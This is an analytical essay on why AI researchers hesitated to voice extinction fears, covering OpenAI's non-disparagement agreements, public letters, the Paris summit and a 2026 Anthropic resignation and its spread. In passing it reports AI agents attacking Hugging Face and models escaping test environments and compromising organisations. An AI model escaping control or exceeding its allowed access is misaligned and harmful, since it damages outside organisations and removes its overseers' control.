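In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Within a week of Piper's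 first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and that they could keep their equity.

Such a contract works differently from ridicule. In the threshold model, each person who speaks makes it a little easier for the next. A contractual penalty doesn't shrink, because somebody who stands to lose $1 million would still lose it after forty colleagues had spoken. No signed statement could have started a cascade among people in that position. But OpenAI removed the threat with a single decision, which isn't possible with ridicule.

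The contract also differed from the stigma in that it restricted criticism of OpenAI rather than discussion of AI risk. A former employee could tell a conference that AI might kill everyone, but would risk their equity by adding that OpenAI was being careless. This restriction mattered because outsiders could work out the general argument about AI risk themselves, but needed insiders to tell them what was happening at the company. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders also didn't know that it might explain why former employees weren't criticizing OpenAI.

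On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their list of risks ran from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

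- The company will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop criticism about risk.
- Employees can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- The company will support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- The company will not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Two years later the position looked very different. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The signers included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. (Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research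 the article, and it seems to place Hinton's 10–20% estimate in his New York Times interview of 2023, which is too early. Its details need some caution.)

An employee can sign more safely when the chief scientist has signed too. The letter was also milder. It asked a government to support pacing, which does not accuse the signers' employers of anything, whereas the 13 had accused theirs of having financial reasons to avoid oversight. The contrast is still good evidence that employees could talk about the danger more openly in 2026, but weaker evidence that they could criticise their own company.

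In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, such as a model that evades its developer's control, even if the company has broken no law. But the law protects only staff who assess or manage safety risks, so a researcher who trains models might not be covered.

Contracts still limit what the public hears. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models, out of concern for their trade secrets. That is an ordinary commercial reason, but it can also keep findings about dangerous behaviour private.

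### "Doomers" and the Paris summit

In November 2023 the US, the UK and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. Political opinion had already begun to divide. A month earlier the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had listed "existential risk" under the heading "The Enemy" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. People who favoured fast development increasingly called those who worried "doomers". The insult describes a temperament, so people can use it to dismiss both someone who is certain of extinction and someone who gives it a 5% chance, without answering the arguments of either.

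At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The US and the UK declined to sign the summit's declaration, for different reasons. One of the British government's complaints was that the text did not deal properly with national security. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. That August David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, announced that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and in October he accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture regulators.

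Some of this was ordinary disagreement about policy, such as Vance's argument that regulation would entrench the largest companies. The stigma remained among politicians who were worried but avoided saying so. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in his mid-2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. When he and Eliezer Yudkowsky were seeking endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, several members of Congress praised it in private, but none of them would do so in public.

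### Did advocates make it worse?

Soares partly blamed people who shared his fears. He argued that listeners pick up on social cues, so someone who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches them that the subject is embarrassing. That person could instead state the concern plainly and point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies agree. He thought many people working on AI policy in Washington were "being far too cowardly", referring to what they said rather than their tone. His typical example was someone who mainly fears superintelligence but talks to an official about terrorists with bioweapons.

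His best evidence was the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most of the well-known people they had a slight connection to agreed to endorse it. But few celebrities replied to their cold emails, and most people who worked in AI declined to comment. AI workers had the most to lose, so the results suggest that outsiders were more willing to hear the argument than insiders were to agree with it publicly.

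The dispute over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, shows how hard it is to test Soares's advice. He had urged its drafters to say explicitly that AI might cause extinction. They chose a more modest text, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. One drafter, a friend of his, concluded that even this version had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken the bill for an attempt to regulate a normal young industry, since nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for annual reports. He admitted that the veto fitted both views equally well.

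Readers of the essay replied that measured claims persuade better. One argued that speakers shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when their audience doesn't, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots. That reader found it easier to persuade people that "AI is a huge deal" than that an AI might want to take what they have. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which everyday subjects such as jobs did better, offers some support. But it measured concern about AI in general, and a person can become very worried about jobs without thinking about extinction.

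The two sides are partly talking about different speakers. A researcher who calls the risk small but worth preparing for is being candid if they put it at 2%. One who uses the same words but puts it at 50% is understating their view to suit the audience, which is close to what Kristie Dotson called testimonial smothering. Soares's complaint applies only to the second researcher, but listeners can't tell the two apart.

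In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement much closer to what Soares wanted. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon (a former adviser to Donald Trump), Susan Rice (a former adviser to Barack Obama) and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. The demand now had supporters on both political sides, which made them harder to dismiss as a small sect.

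Soares had hoped that politicians, journalists and ordinary neighbours would take the danger seriously by the end of 2025, but it took longer. In September 2026, Newton wrote in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the mainstream had "largely written off existential risk as a fantasy", although this was beginning to change.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, sets out his seven posts. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence that could improve itself. He said the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more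 capable. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes another post, in which he wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it could "kill us all" before the end of the decade.

As Stanciuc explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. Those people could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped.

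Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His reply came about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the posting times encoded in X's post IDs. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed what Coxon had said.

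| Researcher | Left | When | Words that people quoted | Views on X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | "Gambling with our lives" | 169 million in five days |

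Anthropic defended its record. It also pointed to its safeguards, according to Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It did not disown Hubinger, who was still in his job two days later, although he had said all this weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Dario Amodei went further and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he rejected Coxon's remedy, because he wanted companies to pace their work without halting it. His wording was also softer. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026) quoted him as saying that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk that "something goes seriously wrong". Altman and Elon Musk said that they agreed with Amodei, according to James (2026), in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss*.

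Anthropic is an unusual employer because its founders feared AI. Warnings about AI fit the company's reason for existing, so an employee who gives one risks less there than they might at Meta or Nvidia.

### Why did it travel so far?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger over data centres. Three polling and tracking organisations found Americans turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in one survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. On this account, people already disliked AI companies and were ready to believe the worst. Axios likewise thought Americans had soured on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard about extinction.

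Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, emphasises the role of the technology itself. He wrote that many people had tried for years to raise alarm about AI with little success, and that the public became more receptive in 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models had escaped their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. People who had dismissed a machine breaking loose as a film plot could now read about real cases in the news.

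The blogger paddo credits Coxon's colleagues. Earlier resignations had met with silence from inside the companies, but this time current staff confirmed what he said. Paddo follows the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in calling this a preference cascade, in which people reveal hidden beliefs once others do. That fits Coxon's claim about frightened executives, but it doesn't fit Hubinger, who had already been willing to state his belief and now had more people listening. Newton, following The Washington Post, points out that Hubinger had been issuing such warnings for years, and had said in a 2022 talk that an AI that thought it could kill people would probably do it.

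Some critics thought Coxon's posts were part of a planned campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post, and three accounts that write about AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert thinks Coxon probably warned advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which is normal practice, and that nobody involved expected anything like the result. Planning can explain the fast start but not the 169 million views, since not every campaign gets that many.

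The July letter helps to separate these explanations. It came after opinion had turned on data centres and after the models had escaped, and many of its signers were more senior than Coxon, yet it drew far less attention. Anger and alarming incidents can therefore explain why a warning spread further in 2026 than in 2024, but not why September was so different from July. The likelier reasons for that difference are the confirmation by colleagues and the message itself. Leike had complained about a company's priorities and the July signers had asked for help with pacing, whereas Coxon told readers that the people building AI thought it might soon kill them. Luck must have played a part too, since an availability cascade can start from a trivial advantage in timing. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

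### A different kind of penalty

Ridicule did not disappear. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and said Coxon was "huffing the fumes". But most of the hostility concerned Coxon's motives and connections. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer linked funders who had also invested in Anthropic to the accounts that first spread the posts. Thayer suspected an operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Musk called it a "psy op", a few days before saying that he agreed with Amodei about slowing down.

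In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel argued that Coxon had been a "long-time AGI doomer" before he joined either company and had chosen his timing with a network's help. He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. Duncan reviewed the history of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, including its abusive experiments and an affection for autocracy, and argued that this history mattered now that former members were asking for public trust. Others scrutinized Coxon's account data and personal life, which Lambert considered scapegoating.

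Some of these questions were fair. Coxon was partly a witness, reporting what colleagues believed in private, so his connections and experience mattered. Reports of how long he had been at Anthropic ranged from six weeks to four months. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton then supported his account from inside the company, so it no longer depended on his word. The argument that a superintelligence might escape control had never depended on it, and rejecting that argument because of Coxon's friends is stigma in the same sense as rejecting a paper because of its title.

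If Goertzel is right about the dates, Coxon also comes closer than Hinton or Bengio to the pattern of believing in the danger for years before saying so publicly. That would not show that he had feared ridicule, since he may have kept quiet to protect his job or because he thought he could do more good from inside.

### What governments now say

Politicians in Washington responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In January 2025 he had asked Musk about "killer robots annihilating humanity" on his podcast, in a conversation that Soares found a bit dismissive. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence earlier that month, before Coxon resigned. Dozens of members of Congress called for action, most of them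 Democrats, and Thayer cited this as grounds for suspicion. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told parliament that AI posed "risks to national security". By 30 November he was more direct, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and calling for an international agreement. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published his call under the headline *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

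The strongest official language came from China. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi (2026), warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

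Officials in all three countries could therefore talk about keeping control of AI without embarrassment, as their governments had at Bletchley in 2023, but they mostly still avoided the word "extinction". A minister who says "control" can mean anything from a faulty drone to the end of humanity. The phrase "potential pitfalls" in the 2015 open letter was conveniently vague in the same way.

### Do doubters now feel the pressure?

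Worry may have become respectable, but people who think the risk is negligible show little sign of keeping quiet in public. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng dismissed the warnings in interviews that autumn, and Jensen Huang put the risk at zero. In November the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written about common knowledge the year before, published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long essay that distinguishes AI safety from "AI doom". Lambert wrote that complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing. He does worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so he didn't need to dismiss the whole subject to say this.

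Some campaigners want to impose social penalties. One reader responded to Soares's essay by urging others to stigmatise, on moral grounds, the people who work in the AGI industry. But that stigma would affect Hubinger, who is frightened and still works at Anthropic, and not Pinker.

Silent doubters are most likely to be inside the companies. Lambert and his friends elsewhere in the field find that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with "a religious energy", and he thinks that living among them distorts anyone's judgement. He believes that a substantial group of employees share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. An engineer at Anthropic who privately thought the danger was nonsense might well hesitate to tell Hubinger. No such engineer has come forward, which could mean that they are afraid to speak or that hardly any exist. An anonymous survey of the 1,100 people who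 signed the July letter might show which, because some of them may have signed mainly because their colleagues did.
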